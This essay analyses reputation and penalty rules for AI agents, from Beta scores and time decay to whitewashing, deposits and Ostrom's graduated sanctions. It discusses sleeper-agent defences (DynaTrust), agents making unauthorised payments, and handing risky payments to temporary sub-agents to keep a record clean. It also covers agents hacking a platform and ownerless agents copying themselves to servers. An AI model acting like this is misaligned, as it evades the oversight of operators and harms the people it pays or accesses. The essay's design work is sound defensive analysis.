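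A weight of 14 puts the dividing line in the same place as the Bayesian calculation with rates of 1% and 20%, but recovery takes 294 clean orders instead of 14. The Bayesian calculation only distinguishes between two types of agent. The Beta score is an average, so restoring a ratio of 21 good acts to one bad act takes 21 more good acts for every bad one added. An agent with 100 clean orders would need 1,414 more to regain its old score at the same weight. A designer who chooses Ψ based only on the size of the fall could unintentionally make recovery practically impossible.

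The weight also affects how certain the score appears. At Ψ = 20 the purchasing agent and a newcomer both score 0.5, but one more clean order would raise the newcomer to 0.667 and the agent only to 0.512. Jøsang and Ismail show how to convert a record into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1. The newcomer has an uncertainty of 1, while the agent has about 0.48 belief, 0.48 disbelief and 0.05 uncertainty, so a manager can tell an agent with a mixed record from one with no record. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) lists measuring uncertainty in this way among the main ways to combine ratings.

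However, the agent's low uncertainty is partly artificial. It has completed 21 orders, but the formula counts the single violation as 20 observations, which makes the record look like 40. If the violation suggests that someone has hijacked the agent, the manager should be less certain about it than before. The manager could instead discard the old record and keep only the violation. The score would fall to 0.333, below a newcomer's, but 41 clean orders would restore it to 0.955. This suits an agent that may have changed, but it is too lenient towards one that was dishonest all along, because a single clean order would bring it level with a newcomer.

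A designer who wants the strong claim to hold for every agent can cap the credit an agent builds up. Jøsang and Ismail do this with a forgetting factor, which shrinks the old counts each time new feedback arrives. With a factor of 0.95, an agent can never have more than 20 good acts' worth of credit, so a violation with a weight of 40 puts even the most experienced agent below a newcomer. The violation's weight also shrinks with new feedback, so 14 clean orders would bring the agent back to the newcomer's level.

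*Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (2026) describes a Beta score with the opposite priority. An unrated agent has a score of 0.5 with zero confidence, and an agent's score becomes confidently low only after sustained evidence against it. That caution makes sense for ratings from outsiders, who may be mistaken or lying, but a violation the manager has confirmed deserves more weight.

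Using the same penalty weight for every violation is also crude, since an unauthorised payment of $5 matters less than one of $50,000. *Compliance as a Trust Metric* (2026) multiplies the size of each violation by the importance of the rule, then adds the results. A designer could vary Ψ in the same way if serious violations are better evidence of a bad agent. If they are only more expensive, the designer should instead adjust the score that the manager requires for large payments.

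### Additive and multiplicative rules

An additive rule changes the score by a fixed number of points, whatever the current score. Its main advantage is that people can follow it. *Toward Standardized Cross-Vendor Agent Tool Trust Management in Autonomous Networks* (2026) proposes a score for agents' tools that starts at 100 and loses points for each kind of problem, so an engineer can see that "a scope violation costs 15 points". According to the paper, penalties that multiply can stack up. If one misconfiguration triggers three alarms and each halves the score, the score falls to an eighth of its original value.

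An additive rule can also reproduce the Bayesian calculation exactly, because multiplying odds is the same as adding their logarithms. With rates of 1% and 20%, the rule would add 1 point for a clean order and subtract 14 for a violation. The purchasing agent would have 6 points after its violation, and a newcomer would have none.

Some additive rules make each change smaller as an agent's record grows. *SuperLocalMemory* divides each change by 1 + n/100, where n is the number of signals it has already recorded for the agent. A new agent with the full score of 1.0 would lose its right to write to memory, which requires a score of 0.3, after about 27 pieces of flagged content in a row. An agent with the same score and 100 earlier signals would lose it after about 53. This reduces the penalty for an established agent's occasional errors, but it also delays the response if that agent is hijacked.

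A multiplicative rule changes the score by a proportion. The most common kind is a moving average, which mixes the old score with the latest result. *Skillsets on the Chain* (2026) uses one for networked agents, and an agent whose score falls too low may lose its access or deposit. In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026), negotiating AI agents rate each other's conduct from 0 to 1 after each episode and feed the ratings into a similar average.

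A moving average can produce an asymmetry even when it gives good and bad results the same weight. If the latest result makes up 10% of the new score, an agent at 0.9 gains 0.01 for a good act and loses 0.09 for a bad one, while an agent at 0.2 gains 0.08 or loses 0.02. A bad act therefore lowers a trusted agent's score more than a distrusted agent's, and a good act raises it less.

Yu and Singh (2000), in *A Social Mechanism of Reputation Management in Electronic Communities*, proposed an early rule that avoids this at higher levels of trust. They wanted reputations to be "hard to build up, but easy to tear down", to protect people from agents that cheat some of the time. They objected that under Marsh's formula, an agent could cheat quite often while its reputation kept rising. Their scale runs from −1 to 1, with newcomers at 0. A good act closes a fixed share of the gap between the rating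 and 1, and a bad act widens that gap by a larger share. With a reward of 0.05 and a penalty of 0.3, two of the values they tested, about seven good acts offset one bad one for any agent that starts above 0.3. Agents below that level fall to zero or lower after a single bad act.

The designer can also choose directly whether trusted agents should lose more. *Reinforcement learning with reputation-based adaptive exploration promotes cooperation* (2026) has a setting for this. Values above 1 increase the penalty for defectors with a high reputation and the reward for cooperators with a low one, and values below 1 do the reverse. It makes sense to penalise trusted agents more if they have access to more money or get fewer checks, and less if a long record is good evidence that the violation was a rare mistake.

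The next table applies five rules to the purchasing agent. It leaves out time decay and treats each order as an act of full strength.

| Rule | Newcomer | After 20 clean orders | After the violation | Clean orders needed to recover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes' rule, rates of 1% and 20%, half of newcomers honest | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.78 | 14 |
| Additive, Microsoft's defaults | 500 | 700 | 650 | 5 |
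| Multiplicative, *Coopetition-Gym v1*, newcomer at 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.94 | 0.66 | 17 |
| Multiplicative, Yu and Singh, reward 0.05, penalty 0.3 | 0 | 0.64 | 0.49 | 7 |
| Beta, Ψ = 10 | 0.50 | 0.955 | 0.656 | 210 |

The agent still scores higher than the newcomer under all five rules, even though each rule penalises a violation more than it rewards a clean order. The rules differ most in how long recovery takes. The Beta rule and Coopetition-Gym's rule leave the agent with almost the same score, but recovery takes 12 times as long under the Beta rule.

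### Where the three-to-one ratio comes from

Coopetition-Gym compares what a partner did with what it would normally be expected to do, which gives a signal between −1 and 1. Full cooperation closes 10% of the gap between current trust and 1, while full defection removes 30% of current trust. The ratio of the loss to the gain is therefore 3T/(1 − T), where T is current trust. It matches the platform's stated 3 to 1 only when trust is 0.5. At 0.9, full defection lowers trust 27 times as much as full cooperation raises it. At 0.25 the two effects are equal, and below that cooperation has the larger effect, so even the weak claim no longer holds.

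The platform's documentation illustrates the rule with three simulated trajectories. Under constant cooperation, trust rises from 0.2 to nearly 1 in about 60 steps. Under constant defection, it falls from 1 to nearly 0 in about 15. Under the formula, 25 cooperative steps raise trust from 0.2 to 0.94, one full defection lowers it to 0.66, and it takes five defections in a row to bring it back below 0.2. This contradicts the documentation's description of the third trajectory, in which a single defection wipes out 25 steps of accumulated trust over five steps.

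The rule and its rates come from an earlier paper by the same authors, Pant and Yu's *Trust Dynamics in Strategic Coopetition* (2025), which modelled trust between organisations. They simulated 78,125 combinations of settings and reported a median ratio of 3.0 between the rates at which trust erodes and builds. They took this as confirmation that the asymmetry emerges from the model, but both rates are inputs to the model. The five erosion rates they tested, from 0.15 to 0.45, are exactly three times the five building rates, from 0.05 to 0.15, so the median ratio would have been 3 whatever happened in the simulations.

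The outside evidence is also thin. Pant and Yu cite Slovic's 1993 article and a 2001 review of negativity bias, while the documentation for Coopetition-Gym cites a 2013 review of human cooperation. In Eiser and White's analysis of Slovic's survey, bad news had only about one and a half times the effect of good news. Pant and Yu tested their model on the alliance between the carmakers Renault and Nissan from 1999 to 2025, and it matched 49 of 60 points they had drawn from accounts of the relationship. Nobody had measured the companies' trust in each other numerically, so this match can't show whether 3 to 1 fits better than 2 to 1 or 5 to 1.

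Pant and Yu's model also keeps a separate record of reputation damage, which could matter more than the ratio. The recorded damage rises by up to 0.6 after a violation, then fades by 3% per period, and slows the rebuilding of trust while it lasts. With their typical settings, this would extend the purchasing agent's recovery from 17 clean orders to 29. In the formula, the damage only slows recovery, although Pant and Yu describe it as a trust ceiling that keeps damaged relationships from returning to their original state. In their simulations, the median relationship reached 111% of its earlier trust after 35 periods of cooperation.

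A designer could adopt the separate record without the three-to-one ratio. Current trust could then recover at a reasonable pace, and the manager would still see that a violation had occurred.

### How DynaTrust's rule performed

*DynaTrust* (Li, Hu and colleagues, March 2026) provides the fullest test of a Beta score with a penalty weight. It defends teams of AI agents against sleeper agents, which behave well until a trigger sets off an attack.

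In DynaTrust, a small language model first screens each instruction that one agent sends another and lets clearly harmless ones through. The rest go to a jury of sufficiently trusted agents with relevant expertise. Each juror estimates the risk and states its confidence, and the system weights the juror's vote by that confidence and the juror's trust score. The jury then blocks the instruction or lets it pass.

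The verdict then changes the sender's score. A safe instruction adds to the good count, while an unsafe one adds Ψ times as much to the bad count. A second multiplier increases both amounts for critical tasks such as writing code. Li and colleagues say that Ψ should be much greater than 1, but they don't report the value they used. When an agent's score falls below 0.3, the system cuts it off and starts a replica with the same role but without the old agent's memory. This suits a hijacked agent, since the replica doesn't inherit the corrupted instructions. It would help less if the fault were in the underlying model.

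Li and colleagues tested the system on teams of agents writing code. They included five ordinary programming problems for every attack and made some of the coding agents sleepers. The tests covered four frameworks for running agent teams and five language models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which are far behind the best models of late 2026. They compared the system with alternatives, including a policy that isolated an agent after a single failed check.

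| Defence | Attacks stopped | Ordinary tasks completed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 85.4% | – |
| Immediate isolation | 94.8% | 66.5% | 15.3% |
| DynaTrust | 92.4% | 84.9% | 2.2% |

In a workload of 500 tasks and 100 attacks, immediate isolation would stop two or three more attacks than DynaTrust but complete 92 fewer tasks. It would be the better choice only if one successful attack did more harm than roughly 40 failed tasks. That could be true of payments, where one theft may exceed the savings from many orders, but is less likely for routine coding. AgentShield, a rival defence that judges each interaction without considering the agent's history, stopped 48.7% of attacks.

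Li and colleagues also ran DynaTrust without its changing trust scores. The reduced version stopped about 80% of attacks and raised false alarms on 6.6% of ordinary tasks, averaged across the 20 combinations of framework and model. This is good evidence for keeping a record of each agent's behaviour, but it doesn't show that the record should be asymmetric, because Li and colleagues did not report a version with Ψ set to 1.

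Their case study also casts doubt on their claim that one malicious action can cause a rapid collapse in trust. When they followed one sleeper agent through a 100-turn workload with 20 attacks, its score dropped after attacks at turns 7 and 34 and then partly recovered. The system didn't isolate it until turn 69, when its score reached 0.226. The replica's score was about 0.95 within three turns.

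A much larger penalty weight would have isolated the agent sooner. Under the Beta formula, the score of an agent with 20 clean acts falls below 0.3 after one violation only if Ψ exceeds 48. With a weight that large, a single mistaken verdict would also isolate an innocent agent with the same record.

DynaTrust could let the score fall gradually because the jury could still block individual instructions in the meantime. The purchasing agent's manager could similarly require approval for every payment above a set limit while evidence accumulated and the score fell. Without that check, the agent could make several more unauthorised payments before its score fell far enough to stop it.

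## Setting the newcomer's score and tying penalties to an identity

A penalty can't keep an agent's score below a newcomer's if the agent can get a new identity for free. If the purchasing agent's score falls below that level, its operator can drop the old identity and register the agent again, which researchers call whitewashing. The strong claim then fails in practice, however large the penalty weight. A designer can lower the newcomer's starting score or make identities harder to replace, but both burden honest operators.

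### Why cheap identities cost newcomers

*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) models an online community whose members can change names freely. In each round, members meet in random pairs and choose to cooperate or cheat. Two cooperators earn 1 point each. A cheater who meets a cooperator earns 2 points while the cooperator loses 1, and two cheaters earn nothing. After each round, some members leave and newcomers replace them. Members can see everything a partner did under its current name, but nothing it did under earlier names.

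Cooperation is easy to sustain when members have permanent names. Members cheat anyone who broke the rules in the previous round and cooperate with everyone else, including newcomers. A member who cheats gains 1 point immediately and loses 2 in the next round, so cheating is worthwhile only if the member will probably leave before then.

This arrangement fails when names are free, because a cheat can come back under a new name and meet partners who cooperate with newcomers. The community could threaten to stop cooperating for good as soon as anyone cheats. That would deter a rational cheat, but a single mistake or malicious member would end cooperation permanently.

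The alternative is to make newcomers "pay their dues". A newcomer cooperates with established members, who cheat the newcomer about half the time. Being cheated leaves the newcomer 2 points worse off than mutual cooperation would, so the expected loss is about 1 point. That equals the gain from cheating once, so a member no longer gains by cheating and coming back under a new name.

Honest newcomers also lose points to these dues, but they recover some later by collecting dues from others. The net loss is about half a point per member. If a tenth of members leave each round, the average member stays for 10 rounds and earns about 9.5 points instead of 10.

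Friedman and Resnick proved that in a large community where people occasionally make mistakes, no stable arrangement does much better than letting established members take from newcomers. Established members have to earn enough more than newcomers to make their names worth keeping. Taking from newcomers creates that difference with the least waste, because established members gain part of what the newcomers lose. Starting newcomers on small transactions also deters cheats, but nobody gains the value that the newcomers give up.

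Whitewashing can benefit a betrayer even when it still ranks above a newcomer. Under the Beta formula with a penalty weight of 14, the purchasing agent scores 0.583 after its violation, and a newcomer scores 0.5. After one more clean order, the agent would score 0.595 under its old identity but 0.667 under a new one, because the violation slows its recovery. Raising only the penalty weight may mostly encourage operators to register again.

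### Fees, deposits and permanent identities

An entry fee makes dues explicit. If it exceeds what a cheat can gain, newcomers can have full trust from the start. But one fee has to suit everyone. Friedman and Resnick give an example in which a wealthy member values money a hundredth as much as a poor member does. A member earns 10 points over 10 rounds of cooperation, so a poor member won't join if the fee is worth more than 10 points to them. A fee worth even 1 point to a wealthy member would be worth 100 points to a poor one.

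A deposit is cheaper for honest operators because they get it back, but someone must have the authority to decide when an agent forfeits it. Friedman and Resnick saw this as a drawback on an internet where people distrusted central authorities. Inside a company, the manager already confirms violations, so a deposit is easier to arrange.

*Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models how large a deposit would need to be. A better reputation attracts more business, which gives an agent more to lose but also more to steal. Suppose an agent handles $10,000 a month, its operator keeps 2% as a fee, and the operator could steal the full amount once. If the operator values each month's income at 95% of the previous month's, the future fees are worth $4,000, so the operator gains more by stealing. At 99%, they are worth $20,000, which is more than the operator could steal. Both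 the fees and the possible theft grow with the amount of business, so at 95% a better reputation increases the temptation to steal.

In that first case, a deposit of about $6,700 would make theft unprofitable if locking up the money cost the operator 0.5% a month. The deposit would need to be larger to account for what the operator could earn after starting again. Locking up money also makes honest work less profitable, but in the simplified model, where reputations change very slowly, a larger deposit never leads an honest agent to cheat.

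Friedman and Resnick's preferred remedy is an identity that cannot be replaced. An intermediary checks a person's real identity and issues one pseudonym for each "arena", such as an auction site. Cryptography keeps the intermediary from learning which pseudonym belongs to whom. Members refuse to cooperate with anyone who lacks one. In the model, this restores almost full cooperation, and newcomers no longer have to accept poor treatment while they build a reputation. For AI agents, the permanent identity would have to belong to the operator, because an operator can create as many agents as it likes.

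Without permanent identities, operators can also use fake customers to give new agents a good record. *AgentValve* (2026) reports that on each blockchain measured in a study of ERC-8004, one top rating was enough to lift the median rated agent above a trust threshold of 90 out of 100. Xiong and colleagues found suspected fake feedback on 81% of the agents registered on Ethereum that offered a service. A low starting score deters whitewashing only if agents must do real work to raise it.

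### Starting scores in current systems

The next table compares a newcomer with the purchasing agent under four rules, after the agent has completed 20 clean orders and committed one violation. The comparison ignores time decay and, for the first rule, assumes that the violation counts as flagged content and that the maximum score is 1.0.

| Rule | Newcomer | Purchasing agent | Immediate effect of a new identity |
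|---|---|---|---|
| *SuperLocalMemory*, as described | 1.0 | 0.975 | +0.025 |
| *SuperLocalMemory*, as tested | 0.667 | 0.917 | −0.25 |
| Neutral start, plain success rate | 0.5 | 0.952 | −0.452 |
| Cautious lower estimate, newcomer set to 0 | 0 | 0.773 | −0.773 |

*SuperLocalMemory* describes a system in which every agent starts with full trust, but its evaluation starts agents at 0.667 and makes them earn more. The purchasing agent scores below a newcomer only if newcomers start with full trust. The test results are evidence for the version with partial trust, in which agents that behaved well reached about 0.945 and one that poisoned the memory from the start fell to 0.048.

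Full trust is the easiest starting score to exploit, because an agent can erase every penalty by taking a new identity. It is reasonable where the user decides which agents can connect, as on a personal computer, but risky on an open marketplace. Partial trust doesn't remove the problem, because an agent that had fallen below the system's 0.3 threshold for writing to memory could still regain access by re-registering.

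The cautious lower estimate in *Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* is undefined for an agent with no record, because the formula divides by the number of outcomes. If the software used its neutral starting score of 0.5 here too, an agent would drop to 0.21 after its first success and not get back above 0.5 until its fourth success in a row. Setting the newcomer's cautious score to 0 avoids this drop. No agent could then rank below a newcomer, so whitewashing would never raise a score, but the strong claim could never hold.

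The same system keeps a separate score for each domain, or area of work. An agent trusted to write code starts at 0.5 when it first handles medical information, so it can't use a good record on easy work to get sensitive work. But an agent that betrayed trust in one domain also starts at 0.5 in the next. That is fair if the agent broke the payment rules because it misunderstood them. If it evaded them deliberately, a manager should count the violation in other domains, but not the credit the agent earned for clean orders.

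### How time decay can undo a penalty

The conflict-resolution system's drift towards 0.5, with its half-life of 30 days, restores trust in a betrayer that does nothing:

trust now = 0.5 + (last trust − 0.5) × 0.5^(idle days / 30)

Under this rule, an agent with a score of 0.1 returns to 0.3 after 30 idle days and to 0.4 after 60. If access required a score of 0.3, the agent would regain it after a month without any repair or supervised work, even if it spent that month suspended. Waiting would never raise its score above a newcomer's, but the difference would soon be too small to affect what the agent could do.

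A designer can instead reduce the counts of good and bad acts behind the score by the same proportion. The table compares three rules for an agent with 1 good act and 17 bad ones. The second and third rules halve both counts every 30 days.

| Rule | At first | After 30 idle days | After 60 idle days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score moves towards 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Beta score with shrinking counts | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.19 |
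| Plain success rate with shrinking counts | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

The plain success rate stays the same, but the smaller counts reflect the age of the evidence, so new behaviour moves the score faster in either direction. The Beta score still rises slightly, because its imaginary good and bad acts carry more weight as the real evidence shrinks.

ElSalamouny, Krukow and Sassone, in *An analysis of the exponential decay principle in probabilistic trust models*, analysed forgetting factors like Jøsang and Ismail's, which apply only when new feedback arrives, so waiting doesn't change the score. In their example, an agent succeeds five times and then fails once. The ordinary Beta score is 0.75. If each new observation halves the weight of the old ones, the score is just under 0.5. Four more successes would raise it to 0.73, almost its level before the failure.

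Such fast forgetting throws away useful evidence if an agent's true success rate never changes, but it makes sense if the agent switches between good and bad states, because recent behaviour is then a better guide. ElSalamouny and colleagues describe an agent that succeeds 95% of the time in its good state and 5% in its bad one. On average, the good state lasts for 100 interactions and the bad one for only four, so a penalty lasting hundreds of orders would continue long after the bad state had ended.

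After the unauthorised payment, however, waiting won't correct the agent's instructions or remove a hijacker. Idle time should make the manager less certain about the agent, but only a repair or a run of supervised orders should restore its payment rights.

### Which part of an agent should carry the penalty

"The purchasing agent" could mean a running copy, its stored memory, the model version it runs on, or the product its operator deploys. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a home assistant that starts 17 copies of itself and consults other companies' agents to improve an internet connection. Months later, investigators find that the agents had used a defence contractor's network without permission. Some of the agents no longer exist, and the rest report that they followed the rules.

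Who should be penalised depends on the purpose of the penalty. If the score is meant to predict behaviour, the penalty should fall on whoever was at fault, but if the penalty is meant to deter, it should fall on someone who can respond to it and can't easily escape it.

Arbel and colleagues illustrate deterrence with identical twins, Anna and Betty. Whenever either does wrong, Anna gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't deter Betty. If both twins are satisfied whenever either gets what she wants, Anna will willingly take the blame, and only punishing both will work. Copies of an agent working on the same task may resemble the twins in the second case, but agents that merely run on the same model may have only their faults in common.

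**The running copy.** Stopping the copy that made the payment is the quickest way to limit the damage, and it may be enough if a malicious email affected only that session. But a copy that exists for a few minutes has no future business to lose, so a low score is unlikely to deter it. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) says that agents can create copies and sub-agents without registering them or recording the authority under which they act. A purchasing agent could therefore hand a risky payment to a temporary sub-agent and keep its own record clean. A better unit for the score may be the "collection", the paper's term for an agent and all those acting under authority derived from it.

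If false information in memory caused the violation, the manager should quarantine the memory and can start a clean replica, as DynaTrust does. But if the model or its instructions caused it, giving the replica a newcomer's score would be whitewashing by the company itself. The replica should keep the old agent's violation on its record until it passes a test on the kind of order that went wrong.

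Keeping an agent's record may also help when the agent cares about its future work. Wulf Kaal argues that the risk of losing a reputation can discourage misconduct under certain conditions (abstract in *Kaal on Legal Rights for Intelligent Agents*, Legal Theory Blog, 2026). Keeping the record and whatever the agent needs to resume work can also make accepting a temporary pause better for the agent than resisting it. An indefinite pause weakens that incentive and can reverse it.

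**The model version.** If a violation by one copy of a model is evidence about the other copies, then the other copies' clean records are evidence too. Suppose a company runs 100 copies of the purchasing agent, and together they have completed 2,000 clean orders and made one unauthorised payment. If every copy had a fault that caused such a payment on 1% of orders, there would have been about 20. The cause is therefore probably rare or specific to one copy. The manager could give the same order to the other copies with real payments switched off, and suspend payment rights for all copies if they also attempt an unauthorised payment.

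A single score for the whole fleet would hide the problem. With a penalty weight of 20, it would fall only from 0.9995 to 0.990, while a separate score for the copy at fault would fall from 0.955 to 0.5. The manager needs the fleet score to see how the model usually behaves and the copy's score to know where to look for the cause.

Penalising a model version also affects every company that uses it, including those that give it better instructions and tighter limits. And a developer could escape the penalty by releasing a new version. An update may have fixed the fault, so the old violation should lower the new version's starting score only until tests show that it has.

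The operator usually outlasts its agents, earns money from them and can repair them, so it is the strongest candidate for a penalty meant to deter. US courts already look for a person behind the software in some cases, though deciding which person is harder. Techdirt reported in August 2026 that the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, had ruled that a person, not the AI agent, does the "accessing" under the federal hacking law.

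Arbel and colleagues argue that penalising people is necessary but not enough. An operator may be abroad, bankrupt or hard to find, and even a careful one can't check every decision. They propose an "A-corp", a legal entity that AIs would run and humans would own. It would hold money and computing power, and a digital certificate would link each action to the A-corp responsible. Fines would take away resources that its AI managers need, giving them a reason to supervise their sub-agents. The proposal would require new laws, and it assumes that badly run A-corps would fail before doing too much harm. An owner might also abandon one A-corp and set up another, so the owner's record would have to carry over to the new one.

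*The Agent Economy* (2026) compares making a human sponsor liable, requiring insurance and requiring the agent to post a deposit. The paper favours starting with sponsors and moving gradually towards the other two, on the expectation that liable sponsors will keep agents under tight control. The manager wants that control over an agent that has just made an unauthorised payment. Insurance would add a useful signal, since an insurer that charged more after violations would have its own reason to track them.

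A developer should share the penalty when its product made the violation easy. *Acting with AI* (2026) considers an agent that responds to criticism by publishing a personal attack. The operator's fault depends on how much freedom it knowingly gave the agent and whether it ignored warning signs. The developer may carry the main liability if the product could publish harmful claims without detailed permissions or a review step. By the same reasoning, the purchasing agent's developer is more at fault if the software had no option to require approval for payments, and the operator is more at fault if it switched that option off.

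### Agents with no owner

All of these arrangements assume that someone can trace an agent to a person or company. In November 2026, California sued OpenAI because about 700 of the company's agents had hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Lopez (2026), in *The OpenAI hacking case shows corporate liability can work*, notes that the state knew whom to sue because the agents belonged to OpenAI. Lopez, who runs the AI Rights Institute, contrasts this with a hypothetical agent that controls its own cryptocurrency wallet and has copied itself to a rented server. Nobody has documented such an agent, but Lopez sees no technical obstacle to one.

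Several proposals would make agents easier to trace. The Agent Name Service, which the Linux Foundation launched as a project in November 2026, is meant to do for agents what domain names and security certificates do for websites. Senator Mark Warner wants a federal registry of trusted AI agents, according to CBS News' *Consumers need protection from AI agents, lawmaker says*. Lopez also calls for an AI credit system. A name or registry entry shows who is responsible for an agent, but a manager could learn little about the risk without a credit record of the agent's behaviour. That record would be easy to abandon unless it were tied to a durable identity.

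Registration can't force an ownerless agent to identify itself, but other agents and companies can refuse to deal with it. In Friedman and Resnick's model, members likewise refuse to deal with other members who have no permanent identity. A company that still wants to trade with such an agent could require a deposit before each transaction. *AgentValve* warns that a reputation score doesn't limit how much a buyer can lose in a single payment, so the company should never entrust the agent with more money than the deposit covers.

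## What Ostrom's graduated sanctions are and how well they are supported

Many communities that have shared land or water for centuries start with penalties much milder than refusing to deal with an agent or demanding a deposit before every transaction. In *Governing the commons*, Ostrom (1990) looked for features that such communities had in common and listed eight design principles, the fifth of which is graduated sanctions. People who break the rules are likely to face penalties that depend on "the seriousness and context of the offense". Other users of the resource, or officials who answer to them, impose these penalties.

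That wording doesn't mention repeat offences, which appear in Ostrom's cases and her explanation of them. She called her list of principles speculative and declined to say that any of them was necessary for success.

### Sake in Japan and pennies in Spain

One of Ostrom's cases draws on Margaret McKean's study of the Japanese villages of Hirano, Nagaike and Yamanoka. Villagers shared mountain land that supplied timber, thatch, firewood and fodder, and a headman decided when each harvest could begin. Most villages hired "detectives", who patrolled on horseback every day. Anyone they met on the mountain while it was closed was clearly breaking the rules.

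For an occasional offence, a detective could demand and keep cash and sake. The offender also lost the illegal harvest and had to pay the village a fine to get back any tools and horses. These fines ranged from very low to extremely high, depending on how serious the offence was and how readily the offender made amends. The written codes set higher penalties for repeat offenders, and in the worst cases a village could ostracise or banish them.

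The villages also allowed for circumstances. A detective in Hirano once found 30 people on the closed mountain, including the heads of leading households, cutting poles to support their vegetables. They thought the headman had set the opening date so late that they might lose the crop. The village still fined them, but the fine was a donation to the school.

In the irrigated farmland around Castellón in Spain, the main temptation was to take water out of turn. The historian Thomas Glick analysed the surviving books of fines, which list 441 fines in 1443 and 499 in 1486. Guards started about two-thirds of the cases and farmers the rest. The rules allowed high fines, but the actual fines were a few pennies at most. According to Ostrom, they varied with the gravity of the offence, the state of the economy and probably the farmer's ability to pay. She doesn't report higher fines for repeat offences,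 so the evidence for penalties that rise with repetition comes from Japan.

Theft was rare despite the small fines. Ostrom estimates that farmers had about 25,000 opportunities a year to steal water, against roughly 200 recorded thefts. Even if guards missed three thefts out of four, farmers would have taken only about 3% of their opportunities to steal. The records can't show how much of the low rate was due to the fines and how much to the guards.

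Two-thirds of the offenders in Castellón in a year were fined only once. If the fines had fallen at random on its roughly 1,000 households, about 78% of offenders would have been fined only once. The real figure is not far below that, so one fine was weak evidence that a farmer was a habitual offender. But about 4% of offenders were fined more than five times, which would almost never happen by chance. Penalties that rose with each offence would have fallen most heavily on these few persistent offenders, whereas a harsh penalty for a first offence would have fallen mainly on ordinary farmers.

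### Why start with a small penalty

Ostrom explains the small fines with an idea that the political scientist Margaret Levi used to describe taxpayers. Most people choose to follow the rules as long as they believe that others do too, although they know they could be punished for breaking them. They don't need a large fine to start complying again. When they are caught, they also learn that other offenders will probably be caught, which makes it safer to keep complying. News of the offence spreads, so they lose some of their reputation for reliability as well as the money.

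Hardship is another reason. A farmer whose crop is dying may steal water once out of desperation. A large fine could make that farmer resentful and less willing to comply in future, and the neighbour who sets the penalty may be in the same position next year. Other offenders make honest mistakes about what a rule requires. Ostrom warns that people may come to see the rules as unfair if they have no acceptable way to make up for such mistakes.

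Starting with a small penalty also makes monitors' mistakes much less harmful. *Mathematical Modeling of Common-Pool Resources* (2026) compares graduated sanctions with a "grim trigger", under which everyone stops cooperating for good after a single violation. If monitors wrongly accuse an honest user in 1% of seasons, the chance of at least one false alarm within 100 seasons is 63%, and under a grim trigger a single false alarm would end cooperation.

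The paper represents graduated sanctions as a penalty that increases with the number of past violations. This count never falls, so an honest agent with the same 1% rate of false alarms would have about ten violations on its record after 1,000 orders. Mild early penalties protect the agent from the first few false alarms, but it also needs a way to clear its record. The formula doesn't require a mild start, since a penalty that began at a year's suspension and rose from there would also fit it.

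These reasons apply to AI agents to different degrees. False alarms and ambiguous rules affect agents as well as farmers. Resentment is mainly a concern with operators, who may respond to a heavy penalty by leaving or by registering a new agent. Offenders in the Japanese villages couldn't escape a bad reputation by taking a new name, because the villages kept a record of every household, gave rights to the common land only to households, and didn't let a household split in two without permission. If operators can escape a bad reputation by registering a new agent, a small fine may be the only penalty they ever receive.

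Small penalties also suit offences that do limited harm. During a severe drought in Shiwa, another Japanese village, one breach of the dikes could have been disastrous and even the guards were tempted, so all the adult men patrolled the dikes together every night until the emergency was over.

### Evidence from the field

In *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*, Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010) examined 91 studies of the design principles and separately coded 77 cases of communities managing forests, fisheries, pastures or irrigation. For 36 cases, they could tell both whether the community had graduated sanctions and whether it had managed its resource successfully.

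| | Success | Failure | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduated sanctions | 13 | 7 | 65% |
| No graduated sanctions | 4 | 12 | 25% |

The difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.019), and Cox and colleagues call the principle "moderately well supported". The association was much stronger for monitors who belonged to the community or answered to it. In that group, 35 of 38 cases fitted the theory, compared with 25 of 36 for graduated sanctions. Who does the monitoring may therefore matter more than the exact scale of penalties.

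This is field evidence, so it can't show that the sanctions caused the success. A well-run community may find it easier both to protect its forest and to maintain a scale of penalties. Enforcement also varied. Cox and colleagues describe three communities in Maharashtra, India, that all had graduated sanctions on paper, but only the successful one applied them strictly. The table also doesn't show whether a mild first penalty works better than a severe one, because communities without graduated sanctions could have had flat penalties, harsh ones or none at all.

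Historical evidence is less favourable. In *Taking sanctioning seriously*, De Moor, Farjam and colleagues (2021) studied centuries of written rules from 24 commons (land shared by a community) in the Netherlands, Spain and England. The share of graduated sanctions was 7% in the Dutch commons, 1% in the Spanish ones and zero in the English ones. More than half of the Dutch and Spanish rules carried no sanction at all. One of the few graduated sanctions, from the Dutch village of Raalterwoold in 1806, was a fine for taking manure from the common of 2 guilders for a first offence, 6 for a second and 12 for each later one.

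The low figures partly reflect a narrower definition than Ostrom's. De Moor and colleagues used a separate category for penalties that depended on the circumstances or on who the offender was. These accounted for 27% in Spain, and many of them would fit Ostrom's "context of the offense". Written rules can also differ from practice, as in Castellón, where guards charged far less than the rules allowed. Still, many of these commons lasted for centuries with few penalties that rose for repeat offences, which is evidence that such penalties are not essential.

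### Experiments and simulations

*Graduated sanctioning, endogenous institutions and sustainable cooperation in common-pool resources* (van Klingeren and Buskens, 2024) reports a laboratory experiment that comes closer to comparing mild first sanctions with harsh ones. People played a game in which they shared a resource and could sanction each other. Graduated sanctions supported cooperation better than strict ones in the long term. Letting groups choose their own type of sanction, instead of imposing one, helped only in some respects. Because the players were people, the result is more relevant to operators than to the agents they run.

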